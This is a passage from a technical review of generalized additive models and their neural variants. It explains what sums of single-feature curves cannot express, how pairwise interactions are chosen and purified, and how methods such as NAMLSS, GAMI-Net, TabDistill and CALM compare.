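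A NAM can also learn a quantity that nobody can observe directly. A hospital knows whether a Covid-19 patient received a drug and whether the patient died, but not how much the drug changed that patient's risk. Agarwal and colleagues used a NAM to estimate each treatment's benefit from patient information, and fed these estimates into a second model that predicted death. Training passed the errors in those predictions back through the second model to adjust the NAM's curves. In data from over 3,000 patients, the estimated benefit of anticoagulants fell as a marker of inflammation rose, while that of glucocorticoids rose slightly. These curves could be misleading if the patients who received a drug differed from those who didn't in ways the data did not record.

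The paper goes too far in describing NAMs as the only nonlinear GAMs suitable for this job. Splines are differentiable too, and *Structural Neural Additive Models* (Luber, Thielmann and Säfken, 2023) trains them by backpropagation. Its method also moves the knots, the points where the pieces of a spline join, so they can move close together where the data contain a jump and let the curve bend sharply. The whole model needs only a few hundred parameters.

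Trees can also be made differentiable. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2022) does this by replacing hard cuts with soft ones. At a soft cut of 30,000, an applicant with an income of 29,900 might go 48% to the left branch and 52% to the right, and these shares change smoothly if the cut moves. The trees in *NODE-GAM* are "oblivious", meaning that all branches at the same depth use the same feature and cut, so a computer can evaluate them in parallel. Training by gradients also let the team pre-train the model on the features alone, before using any outcomes, which improved accuracy. This could help a lender with many applications on file but few loans old enough to have a known result.

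### Fewer parameters and steadier curves

A separate network for every feature becomes expensive when there are many features. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, train one network for all of them. It takes in a single number and returns 100 outputs, h1 to h100, which serve as building blocks for every curve:

f_i(x_i) = a_i1 h1(x_i) + a_i2 h2(x_i) + ... + a_i100 h100(x_i)

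Only the mixing weights, a_i1 to a_i100, are specific to feature i. The curves for income and age can still look very different because they mix the same building blocks in different proportions. If many features have similar effects, a small set of blocks is enough.

Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, go further and fix the building blocks in advance. They use 100 cosine waves of different frequencies, and training sets only the weight of each wave. The sum approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby inputs have similar outputs. The number of parameters in each model follows from its design:

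| Features | NAM | Shared building blocks | Fixed cosine waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 640,000 | 73,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6,400,000 | 164,000 | 100,000 |

Sharing also makes the curves more consistent. Radenovic and colleagues trained each model 100 times on California house prices, changing only the random starting values. Between runs, the standard deviation of the curves' heights averaged 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for the shared version. The NAM curves varied mostly where the data included few houses. There, a separate network has little data to constrain it, while the shared blocks also learn from the other features.

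With fixed waves, the random start no longer affects the result. Finding the best weights is a convex problem, so there is a single lowest point and every run reaches it. On a small lending dataset, one pass through the data took 5.5 seconds for a NAM on a graphics processor and 0.05 seconds for the cosine version on an ordinary processor. EBMs also took 0.05 seconds, so the speedup is only over other neural methods. The drawback is that an analyst has to set how quickly each curve can bend. A setting that suits a smooth effect will blur a jump, so every run can produce the same wrong curve.

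*Interpretable generalized additive neural networks* (Kraus, Tschernutter and colleagues, 2023) introduces IGANN, a model that trains quickly by combining small networks with boosting. IGANN builds on extreme learning machines, networks in which the hidden weights stay at random values and only the output weights are fitted. Each boosting step is therefore a regularised linear regression, which a computer can solve directly. Training time grows in proportion to the number of cases.

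### Error bands for each curve

In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) replace the rough fan of lines with bands derived from probability theory. They start from the assumption that all weights are probably close to zero, and training sets how strong this assumption is for each feature. After finding the best weights, they use the Laplace approximation, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from those values. The band is narrow if the fit gets worse quickly, because the data then leave little doubt about the curve's shape, and wide if the fit hardly changes.

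When a feature has no effect, the pull towards zero becomes very strong and flattens the curve. In a test with artificial data, the fourth feature had no effect on the outcome. The Bayesian version learned a nearly flat curve for it, while the original NAM learned a jumpy curve that reflected only noise.

The same mechanism can mislead a reader when features overlap. In intensive-care data, the Bayesian model left out bicarbonate, a blood measurement, because another, the anion gap, contained much the same information. A doctor who saw the flat curve could easily conclude that bicarbonate is unrelated to the risk of death.

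The bands are also too narrow for correlated features. To keep the calculation manageable, Bouchiat and colleagues treat the uncertainty in each curve as independent of the others. The band for bicarbonate shows how far its curve could move if the anion-gap curve stayed still, but not how far it could move if the two moved in opposite directions. In the simple case of two straight-line effects whose features have a correlation of 0.9, this makes the bands less than half as wide as they should be. Luber and colleagues avoid this assumption. Their model has only a few hundred parameters, so they can calculate how the uncertainties in all of them are related.

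### Predicting the spread as well as the average

All the models so far predict an average or a probability. An insurer may also want to know how much the costs of similar customers vary. Thielmann, Kruse and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape*, draw separate curves for each parameter of the outcome's distribution. For a bell-shaped distribution these are the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, so each feature has one curve for its effect on the mean and one for its effect on the spread. A single subnetwork per feature can return both. Training minimises, for each case,

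log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second part of the loss penalises errors, but less where the model predicts a large spread. The first part stops the model from predicting a large spread everywhere. In the California housing data, the curves show that prices vary more in districts with higher incomes, which a model that predicts only the average would not show.

The method, NAMLSS, had the best average rank of the ten methods tested, but the comparison put the ordinary models at a disadvantage. On the housing data, its two versions scored 2,667 and 2,329 on a measure of misfit where lower is better, and an ordinary NAM scored 4,251. Thielmann and colleagues had to assign the ordinary NAM a spread, and they used the standard deviation of all house prices, which is far too large because the NAM explains most of the variation in prices. With a constant spread that matched its own errors, it would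 have scored roughly 2,750. GAMLSS, an older statistical method that also models the spread, is a fairer comparison. It scored 3,512 on these data, though on several other datasets the difference between it and NAMLSS was small. Users of NAMLSS also have to choose the type of distribution in advance, and a poor choice can distort every curve.

### Curves inside a larger black box

Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, attach curves to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which they adapt to tabular data. Their NAMformer predicts

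constant + f1(x1) + ... + fK(xK) + G(x1, ..., xK)

where f1 to fK are the usual curves and G is the transformer, which can combine all the features in any way. It predicted about as well as the same transformer without the curves.

The graphs no longer fully describe the model, because nobody can read the transformer G. They may not even describe part of it, since G could capture the whole effect of income and leave the income curve flat. Thielmann and colleagues try to prevent this with feature dropout, which sometimes switches off G, as well as individual curves, during training. They argue mathematically that when only the income curve is left, it has to match the average outcome at each income to predict well.

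With nine features and the 10% dropout rate used in the simulations, a given curve is left on its own only about once in a billion steps. The simulations are better evidence. With nine known effects and a strong interaction among all the features, the curves from the main versions of NAMformer matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.76 to 0.83 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.51 for an ordinary NAM and 0.33 for an EBM with default settings.

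The mathematical argument also concerns a different kind of curve from a GAM's. Suppose only income affects default, but older applicants earn more. The average default rate would then change with age, so a curve that follows this average would slope, while the age curve in a well-fitted GAM would be flat. A lender who read the sloping curve as a GAM curve would wrongly conclude that age itself affects default.

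*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) describes a model that is more flexible than a pure sum of curves but less flexible than an unrestricted black box. Each feature has several candidate networks, and the context determines how much weight each of them gets. A penalty on the differences between the candidates controls how far the model can depart from a sum of curves. On additive artificial data, the model recovered the same curves as a NAM.

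## What a sum of single-feature curves cannot express

Trees and neural networks can both fit almost any curve, so the main limit of a GAM comes from adding the curves together. The card-use curve does not depend on income, so heavy card use has to raise every applicant's score by the same amount, however flexible the curve is.

### An exact test

Suppose f(a, b) is the true score of an applicant with card use a and income b. Take any two levels of card use, a and a′, and any two incomes, b and b′, and calculate

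f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

This is the effect of moving from a′ to a at income b, minus the effect of the same move at income b′. If f is a sum of two curves, g(a) + h(b), each curve's values cancel and the result is zero. The reverse is also true. If the result is always zero, then for any fixed reference values a₀ and b₀,

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀)

which is a curve in a, plus a curve in b, minus a constant. A pattern in two features is therefore additive exactly when the result is zero for every choice of the four values. With more features, every pair has to pass the test at all values of the others.

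A sum of single-feature curves cannot express XOR, the rule that exactly one of two conditions holds. A lender might use this rule to flag inconsistent applications, where someone claims to have a job but reports no salary, or the reverse. The flag is 1 if exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise. For any sum of single-feature curves, the output when both conditions hold, minus the two outputs when only one holds, plus the output when neither holds, must equal 0. For this flag, the result is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

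When the two features are independent and balanced, so that all four combinations are equally common, an additive model can learn nothing from this pattern. With each condition coded as +1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't, y = x1·x2 is +1 when the conditions agree and −1 when they differ. A curve over two values is a straight line, so every additive model has the form c + u·x1 + v·x2. Its mean squared error is 1 + c² + u² + v², which is smallest when c, u and v are all zero. The best additive model therefore predicts zero for everyone, and its AUROC is 0.5.

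The test also puts a lower limit on the worst error. It gives zero for any additive model, so the alternating sum of the model's errors at the four points must equal D, the test's result for f. At least one of those errors is therefore |D|/4 or more in size. For the ±1 product, D is 4, so some prediction is always wrong by at least 1. For two features, Diliberto and Straus showed in 1951 that the smallest achievable worst-case error comes from similar alternating sums around longer closed paths, which move along one feature at a time. *On the theorem of M. Golomb* (Ismailov, 2007) proves a version for any number of features.

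### Why additive models often do well anyway

XOR is an extreme case. Suppose instead that y = x1·x2 and the two features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. This pattern also fails the test, since the four corners give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But y now tends to rise with each feature. At a given x1, the average of y is x1/2, and the best additive fit is

x1/2 + x2/2 − 1/4

The additive fit leaves a residual of (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2). The residual's variance is 1/144 and the variance of y is 7/144, so the fit explains 6/7 (86%) of the variance. The errors are largest at the corners. When both features are 0, the model predicts −0.25, although the product is never negative.

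The formula is the same in both examples, and only the range of the data differs. For two independent features with the same mean m and standard deviation s, the best additive fit explains 2m²/(2m² + s²) of the variance of their product:

| Range of both features (evenly spread) | Variance explained by the best sum of curves |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0% |
| 0 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 to 2 | 98% |

When x2 ranges from 1 to 2, increasing it strengthens the effect of x1 without changing the effect's direction. If x2 instead ranges from −1 to 1, the effect of x1 reverses when x2 changes sign, and its average is zero.

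Many plausible interactions in lending are closer to the milder cases. Suppose heavy card use is dangerous only for people on low incomes, and the four groups below are equally large. The last column shows the best fit that is additive in log-odds:

| Group | True default risk | Additive model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, heavy card use | 30% | 27% |
| Low income, light card use | 5% | 8% |
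| High income, heavy card use | 5% | 8% |
| High income, light card use | 5% | 2% |

The model correctly ranks low-income heavy users at the top, but it predicts less than half the true risk for the last group and wrongly makes risk depend on card use among people with high incomes. Neither mistake would lower the AUROC, because reordering groups with the same true risk does not change it.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a bicycle rental dataset in which rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days but have one broad midday peak on days off. A GAM has only one curve for the hour, so it averages the two patterns. Because there are more working days than days off, the GAM probably predicts a commuter rush on Sunday mornings.

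### Main effects, pairs and higher orders

The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance) measures how much of a pattern a GAM has to miss. It splits any pattern F into pieces that involve more and more features:

F(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + (terms for three or more features)

The constant f0 is the overall average of F. If the features are independent, the main effect fi is the average of F at each value of feature i, minus f0. The pairwise effect fij is the average of F at each combination of values of features i and j, minus the constant and the two main effects. Higher-order effects are defined in the same way. With ten features, there are 10 main effects, 45 pairwise effects and 968 higher-order effects.

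If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their product x1·x2 is the sum of four uncorrelated pieces, 1/4, (x1 − 1/2)/2, (x2 − 1/2)/2 and (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2). The variances of the pieces therefore add up to the total variance, 3/144 + 3/144 + 1/144 = 7/144.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that when features are independent, the best additive fit is the constant plus the main effects. An additive model's expected squared error therefore cannot fall below the variance of the interactions plus any noise in the outcome. Adding terms for pairs of features can recover the pairwise interactions. On the real classification datasets that Selbæk and Hammer tested, additive splines had a modestly lower average AUROC than black-box models (0.900 versus 0.917).

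The decomposition also shows that different-looking rules can contain the same interaction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, compare "both conditions hold" with "at least one condition holds". When the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, the two rules have identical main effects and a quarter-strength XOR term, which is added in one rule and subtracted in the other. The main effects explain two thirds of the variance of either rule, but none of the variance of XOR.

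When features are correlated, interactions are harder to separate from single-feature effects, because one feature's curve can stand in for part of an interaction. Suppose x1 and x2 are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are independent, a sum of curves explains none of the variance of x1·x2. At a correlation of 0.5 it explains 64%, and at 0.8, 95%. The fitted curves are U-shaped, because x1² and x2² resemble x1·x2 when the features move together. They show each feature raising the outcome at both extremes, although the true formula has no such terms. The fit would also get worse in a population where the two features were less correlated. For this reason, Lengerich and colleagues argue that an interaction has a definite size only for a stated distribution of the data.

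### Additive on which scale?

Whether a pattern is additive can depend on the scale used for the outcome. Suppose the price of a flat is its floor area times a local price per square metre. An extra 50 square metres adds 150,000 where the local price is 3,000 and 300,000 where it is 6,000, so price is not additive in the two features. The logarithm of price is additive, because log(area × local price) = log(area) + log(local price). Doubling the area adds about 0.69 to the natural logarithm of price, whatever the local price. A GAM with a logarithmic link function can represent this pattern, or any other product of positive factors, exactly.

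A model with no interaction term can still show an interaction in probabilities. Suppose an applicant's log-odds score is −2.2 and each of two risk factors adds 0.9. The risk is 10.0% with neither factor, 21.4% with either one and 40.1% with both. The test gives zero in log-odds, but in percentage points it gives 40.1 − 21.4 − 21.4 + 10.0 = 7.3. A lender who calculates expected losses in money would therefore see the two factors reinforce each other.

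A change of scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order also preserves whether a feature's effect is positive, negative or zero. It therefore cannot make a pattern additive if a feature's effect disappears or reverses depending on another feature, as with card use in the table above and with XOR.

### Why larger subnetworks do not help

In an ordinary neural network, the units in the first layer combine all the features. By the early 1990s, mathematicians had proved that such networks, with enough units, can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy.

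Each subnetwork in a NAM takes one feature as input, and the model combines features only in the final sum. Its score therefore passes the four-value test exactly, whatever the subnetworks' size or weights, so at least one prediction on the ±1 product is wrong by at least 1. Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026) make the same point with calculus in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*. The cross-derivative, which measures how fast the slope for one feature changes as another feature moves, is zero everywhere for a NAM but 1 everywhere for x1·x2.

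Kolmogorov and Arnold proved that every continuous function of several variables can be built from single-variable functions and addition. Their construction needs two rounds of curves, and the second round acts on sums from the first. A GAM has only one round, followed at most by a fixed link function, so the theorem does not imply that a GAM can express every continuous function.

Mixing the features before drawing the curves removes the limit. For example,

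x1·x2 = (x1 + x2/4)² − (x1 − x2/4)²

The right-hand side is a sum of two curves, each drawn over a weighted combination of the features. Phan and colleagues prove that models of this form can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. They tested them on 243,746 mathematical knots, using 17 measurements of each knot to predict a property with 14 possible values:

| Model | Parameters (approximate) | Accuracy |
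|---|---|---|
| NAM | 210,000 | 92.4% |
| Curves over 17 learned mixtures | 210,000 | 95.0% |
| Curves over 64 learned mixtures | 790,000 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary neural network | 12,000 | 95.8% |

The NAM had about 17 times as many parameters as the ordinary network but was less accurate, so a lack of capacity probably does not explain the gap. Using mixtures of features makes the model harder to read, because a curve over "income minus a quarter of age" does not show what either feature contributes.

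The guarantee is also limited in practice. With ten features and a twice-differentiable pattern, halving the guaranteed error takes about 23 times as many mixtures. The theorem proves that suitable mixtures exist, but training may not find them.

### Pixels and words

Agarwal and colleagues claim that NAMs lose only a little accuracy on tabular data, where a column such as income means something by itself. A single pixel in a photograph usually doesn't, since shifting a picture of a cat slightly to the left changes the brightness of many pixels but not what the picture shows.

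An additive model cannot represent even an edge, one of the simplest elements of an image. In a black-and-white image, an edge lies between two neighbouring pixels if exactly one of them is dark, which is the XOR function. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but if each is dark half the time, the best additive fit is still a constant. The model would also be unreadable, since a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, would need 150,528 curves.

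In text, one word can change the effect of another, which a sum of single-word effects cannot express. "Good" makes a review more positive and "bad" makes it more negative, but "not" reverses both. If the features only record which words occur, no model can tell "the bank sued the customer" from "the customer sued the bank". Additive models can still work on text when single words are strong evidence, as in the spam emails that Lou and colleagues classified.

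For images, units larger than single pixels work better. BagNet, designed by Brendel and Bethge, applies a neural network to each small square patch of an image and averages the evidence from all the patches. The network can combine pixels freely within a patch. A heat map shows how much each patch contributed, but not how the network combined the pixels inside it. According to *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022), this approach makes decisions easier to explain but somewhat less accurate. *Patchnet* (2017) describes the choice of patch size as a trade-off between detail in the explanation and classification accuracy.

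### Learning from fewer cases

These limits also mean that a sum of curves needs much less data than a model that allows any interaction among features. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, showed that under some smoothness conditions, spline estimates approach the sum of curves with the smallest possible squared error at the same rate for any number of features as for one.

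Hamers and Kohler set out the rates. If the pattern has p continuous derivatives and there are n cases, the squared error of a suitable additive estimate shrinks as n^(−2p/(2p+1)). Without the assumption of additivity, the best rate that any method can guarantee with d features is n^(−2p/(2p+d)). For twice-differentiable patterns with ten features, these are roughly n^(−0.8) and n^(−0.29). The difference in the amount of data is large:

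| Reduction in squared error | Extra data, additive | Extra data, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 2.4 times as many cases | 11 times as many |
| By 90% | 18 times as many | 3,200 times as many |

The additive model's error shrinks quickly towards the variance of the interactions it can't represent, while the unrestricted model's error shrinks slowly towards zero. As a rough illustration, suppose both rates hold exactly, with a multiplying constant of 1 and a total variance of 1. If interactions account for 10% of the variance, the unrestricted model becomes more accurate than the additive one at about 3,000 cases. If they account for 2%, it needs about 900,000. Real constants differ from problem to problem, so these figures show only how strongly the number of cases needed depends on the size of the interactions.

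The number of features still matters for additive models, but much less. *Additive model pros and cons*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a bound in which the error grows in proportion to the number of features. Under that bound, keeping the same error when going from 10 features to 100 would take about 18 times as much data.

The slow rate is a worst case over all smooth patterns, and a flexible model may do much better on a simple one. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that deep networks can reach the additive rate, up to a factor of log³ n, when the true pattern is additive, even if the networks aren't built to be additive. They reach the same rate for products of single-feature curves, which a GAM can't represent on the original scale. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional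 functions* (2026) covers patterns built by applying one function to the output of another. The rate for these patterns depends on the hardest of the functions, and not necessarily on the total number of features.

These results make the case for additive models on large datasets weaker than Stone's comparison suggests, but they are less informative about small datasets. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires a network with few active weights and training that comes close to the lowest possible error. With ten features and 10,000 cases, the additive rate is about 114 times better than the unrestricted one, but the theorem's bound also includes a factor of log³ n, about 780, which more than cancels the benefit. Schmidt-Hieber thinks this factor is probably an artefact of the proof, but warns that large constants could spoil the results for small samples.

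## Adding interactions between pairs of features

A GAM can represent a case where heavy card use is dangerous only for people on low incomes if it has one more term, which depends on both features. Lou and colleagues introduced models of this kind in 2013 and called them GA2Ms:

g(E[y]) = β + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The second sum covers only selected pairs of features. Each pair term fij is a surface, which the software draws as a heat map with one feature along each axis and colour showing the contribution. A person could still work out a prediction by hand by adding the constant, one value from each curve and one value from each heat map.

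A heat map is harder to read than a curve because it shows a correction to the curves. In the earlier example of four groups of borrowers, the best additive model was wrong by 3 percentage points in every group. If the curves stay the same, the heat map's values must be about +0.15 log-odds for low-income heavy users, −0.50 for each of the two mixed groups and +0.95 for high-income light users. The highest value is for some of the safest applicants, so a lender who looked only at the heat map would misunderstand the model.

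### Ranking the pairs

With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so 35 features give 595. One of Lou and colleagues' datasets had 5,000 features and about 12.5 million pairs. Ideally, an analyst would fit a full surface for every candidate pair, add the best one, refit the whole model and repeat. This is far too slow, so they devised a quick test called FAST, which is now the standard method in EBM software.

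FAST looks for patterns in the errors that remain after the model has fitted its single-feature curves. For each pair, it works as follows:

1. Sort the values of both features into a few bins. Lou and colleagues used eight.
2. Cut each feature's range once, which divides the cases into four quadrants.
3. Fit a very crude surface, the average remaining error in each quadrant, and calculate how much squared error it removes.
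4. Repeat this for all 49 combinations of cuts, and take the largest reduction as the pair's score.

If the errors in a quadrant add up to T and the quadrant has n cases, the reduction in squared error is the sum of T²/n over the four quadrants. For each pair, the computer needs only one pass through the data to build a table of running totals. It reads T and n for one quadrant from the table and gets the values for the other three by subtraction.

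Well-fitted curves leave errors that add up to about zero in every bin of each feature. The four error totals must then follow the pattern +T, −T, −T, +T, so FAST in effect detects an XOR pattern. In the lending example, the average errors are +3, −3, −3 and +3 percentage points. With 10,000 applicants, 2,500 in each group, each total is 75 in size and the pair's score is 4 × 75²/2,500 = 9. By a rough calculation, the highest chance score among 594 pairs that don't interact would be about 1. With 1,000 applicants, the interacting pair would score only about 0.9, and FAST could easily rank a pair that doesn't interact above it.

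In the team's own tests, FAST's accuracy also depended on the amount of data. With 10 features and a million cases, it usually ranked every true interaction above every false one. With 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, it needed at least a million cases to get an average precision above 0.7 (1 means that all the true pairs come first). On 10,000 cases from a formula with 11 interacting pairs, it ranked ten of them at the top and a false pair above the eleventh. FAST took less than a second, while Grove, probably the most accurate method at the time, took almost a week.

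FAST examines each pair in isolation, so it can select false pairs when features are correlated. If income interacts with card use, and rent closely follows income, then rent and card use will also appear to interact. Lou and colleagues tested this with a correlation of 0.95. FAST selected a false pair, but the pair's term quickly lost weight as boosting continued.

An analyst can also choose the terms by hand. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, trained an EBM to imitate a black-box controller for an offshore wind farm. When the farm had produced more than its schedule, one of the model's curves steered it toward continuing to do so, even if the surplus was only a forecasting error. The team replaced this curve with a pair term that also depended on the forecasting error, and changed other terms that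 an expert could not justify. In simulations on Belgian data, the automatic model saved 89% of the costs of an uncontrolled farm and the expert version saved 80%.

### Fitting the chosen pairs

Once FAST has ranked the pairs, the EBM freezes its curves and uses boosting to fit the top pairs to the remaining errors. According to Koike, the software defaults to five pairs per feature, which would mean 175 heat maps for 35 features.

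To build these surfaces, Lou and colleagues use small decision trees whose three cuts are chosen together. One cut divides the range of the first feature, and each side then gets its own cut on the second. The algorithm tries both orders of the features and keeps the better tree. An ordinary decision tree works poorly here because it chooses its first cut alone, and at this stage no cut on a single feature reduces the error, so the position of that first cut is arbitrary. As with curves, the trees for a pair add up to a lookup table, this time with rows and columns.

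Adding interactions between pairs of features to a plain GAM lowered its error by an average of 16% on five regression datasets and 19% on five classification datasets. Random forests averaged 17% and 21% less error than the plain GAM. On the letters task, where plain GAMs did badly, adding interactions cut the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6%, much closer to the random forest's 6.2%.

However, the models in this comparison had up to 1,000 pair terms, far more than anyone would read. FAST's choice of pairs also accounted for only part of the improvement. On a telecommunications dataset with 1,128 possible pairs, adding 1,000 random pairs lowered the error from 21.6 to 11.4, nearly as much as adding the 1,000 that FAST chose, which lowered it to 10.6. Selection mattered more on a dataset with 5,000 features, where random pairs reduced the error rate from 3.95% to 3.53% and FAST's pairs reduced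 it to 2.91%.

### Pairs as small neural networks

Neural additive models can include pairs by giving some subnetworks two inputs. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, do this in three stages. First, they train all the single-feature networks and drop those that barely improve predictions on held-out data. They then rank the pairs with a version of FAST, train networks for the top 20 pairs on the remaining errors, and drop the weak ones. Finally, they retrain all the remaining networks together, so the curves can adjust to the heat maps, whereas in an EBM the curves stay fixed.

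GAMI-Net considers a pair only if at least one of its features has kept its own curve, a rule that statisticians call weak heredity. If 10 of 35 features keep their curves, the number of candidate pairs falls from 595 to 295. Yang and colleagues support the rule by citing an analysis of many published experiments. The rule would wrongly exclude the pair in the earlier example of inconsistent loan applications, because neither having a job nor reporting a salary predicts the flag alone. Removing the rule made almost no difference to accuracy on the three datasets they tried, so those datasets probably contained few or no patterns like this.

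The training also includes a penalty that keeps single-feature effects out of the heat maps. For a curve h_j and a heat map f_jk that share feature j, it is

λ × | average of h_j(x_j) · f_jk(x_j, x_k) |

If the heat map contains a second copy of the income curve, the two tend to have the same sign for each person, so the average product of their values is large. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) notes that heredity is a hard constraint in GAMI-Net while this penalty is soft, so λ must be set to limit this duplication without losing too much accuracy.

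On data about which bank customers open a deposit account, the overlap between curves and heat maps was 1.02 for an EBM and 0.03 for GAMI-Net with λ = 0.1. Their AUROCs were almost the same, 0.932 and 0.933. Raising λ to 1 nearly eliminated the overlap but lowered GAMI-Net's AUROC to 0.919.

The penalty compares a heat map only with curves that are still in the model, so if the income curve has been removed, a heat map of income and age can hold the whole effect of income. The penalty can also miss an income effect in the heat map if its shape differs from that of the income curve. For example, the average product of a U-shaped effect and a straight income curve can be zero.

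Yang and colleagues showed the benefit of dropping terms on artificial data in which only six of 100 features mattered. With 10,000 cases, GAMI-Net's typical error was 1.04, close to the unavoidable noise of 1, while the EBM's was 1.80. The EBM kept a curve for every feature, and the true effects were smooth, which suits neural networks. On 20 real regression datasets, neither method was consistently better.

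### One model, several drawings

A GA2M's predictions do not determine how its effects should be divided between curves and heat maps. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the model predicts x1·x2. All three rows below give exactly the same predictions:

| Drawing | Constant | Each curve, at 0 and 1 | Heat map if neither is 1 | If exactly one is 1 | If both are 1 |
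|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong curves | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Balanced | 1/4 | −1/4, +1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

A reader of the first row would conclude that neither feature matters alone. In the second row, each feature alone seems to raise the prediction by 1, and the interaction seems to be negative. The third row uses the same split of x1·x2 as the previous section. With a = x1 − 1/2 and b = x2 − 1/2, it is

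x1·x2 = 1/4 + a/2 + b/2 + ab

The product terms that statisticians add to linear models have the same problem. As Lengerich and colleagues point out, the size of the single-feature effects depends on where each feature's zero is. For example, x1 + x2 + x1·x2 has two single-feature effects and an interaction, but it equals (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which has only an interaction.

### Purifying the heat maps

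Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as variation that no smaller set of features can explain. This definition leads to the functional ANOVA decomposition, and their algorithm converts a finished model to that form without changing its predictions. It subtracts the average of each row of the heat map from that row and adds it to the corresponding feature's curve, then does the same for the columns. Once every row and column averages zero, it centres the curves and moves their averages into the constant.

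In the "interaction only" drawing, the row for x1 = 1 contains 0 and 1, which average 1/2. Moving this average to the x1 curve leaves −1/2 and +1/2 in the row. The columns now average −1/4 and +1/4, and moving these averages to the x2 curve leaves +1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and +1/4 in the four cells. After centring, the result is the balanced drawing.

Purifying an interaction table takes one pass when all the cells have equal weight. When features are correlated, correcting the columns changes the rows, so the algorithm has to repeat. Lengerich and colleagues found that most of the correction happens in the first few passes. The method needs a table of values, which an EBM already has, while a neural model's surfaces would first have to be divided into bins. On several real datasets, some effects contradicted their purified versions, so an analyst who interprets unpurified heat maps can draw the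 wrong conclusion.

The averages depend on how common each cell is, so the purified drawing depends on the population as well as the model. For the product of two independent 0/1 features, the results are:

| Share of people with a 1 on each feature | Rise in each curve from 0 to 1 | Share of the variance due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 5% |

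Two lenders with the same model but different customers would therefore get different curves and disagree about whether the interaction matters. Lengerich and colleagues say the right weights are the true frequencies, which nobody knows exactly, so they try three estimates. Equal weights are simple but give combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a 19-year-old with a large pension, as much weight as common ones. The observed frequencies avoid this but are unreliable where there are few cases. The third estimate smooths the observed frequencies.

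### Choosing interactions with a foundation model

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces FAST with a method called TabDistill, which looks for interactions in a stronger black-box model. That model is TabPFN, a transformer trained on a huge variety of artificial tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. For each case, TabDistill hides different sets of features, records how TabPFN's output changes, and fits a short formula that shows which features act together. The interactions found in the most cases become terms in an EBM. The EBM makes the final predictions without TabPFN, so the EBM's graphs still describe the whole model.

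The team compared nine selection methods on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 cases and 10 features. When the EBM could include only one interaction, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.8 for regression error and FAST had 3.6. With eight interactions, TabDistill had 4.2 and FAST had 4.9. FAST was slightly ahead on AUROC with five and six interactions. Ranks do not measure the size of the differences, which was small in the team's example of used Fiat 500 prices, where the average error was 536 with TabDistill and 540 with FAST.

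The comparison also favors TabDistill because its terms can combine more than two features, while FAST can choose only pairs. Of the ten terms TabDistill chose for the Fiat data, four had three features and one had four. Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger terms instead of better selection.

Heat maps are impractical for these larger terms. With 32 bins per feature, a reader would need 32 heat maps to see one three-feature term and 1,024 to see one four-feature term. Jia and colleagues illustrate an interaction between longitude, latitude and type of car by dividing the map into quarters and listing eight median prices. The list is easy to read only because the division is so coarse. The north-east, for example, is the cheapest quarter for sport models, at $5,500, and the most expensive for other models, at $9,800.

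### Curves that change by region

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* describes CALM, a model that uses only curves instead of heat maps. Each feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on other features determine which one applies. In the bicycle rental data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction, while the day-off curve subtracts 122.

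To find the conditions, the training algorithm fits a black-box model and measures how much each feature's effect varies from case to case. If a feature's effect varies a lot, a small decision tree uses the other features to split the cases into regions where the effect varies less. The algorithm keeps the trees that help most in reproducing the black box's predictions, then fits the curves to the original data by boosting. By default a tree has at most two levels, so a feature has at most four curves.

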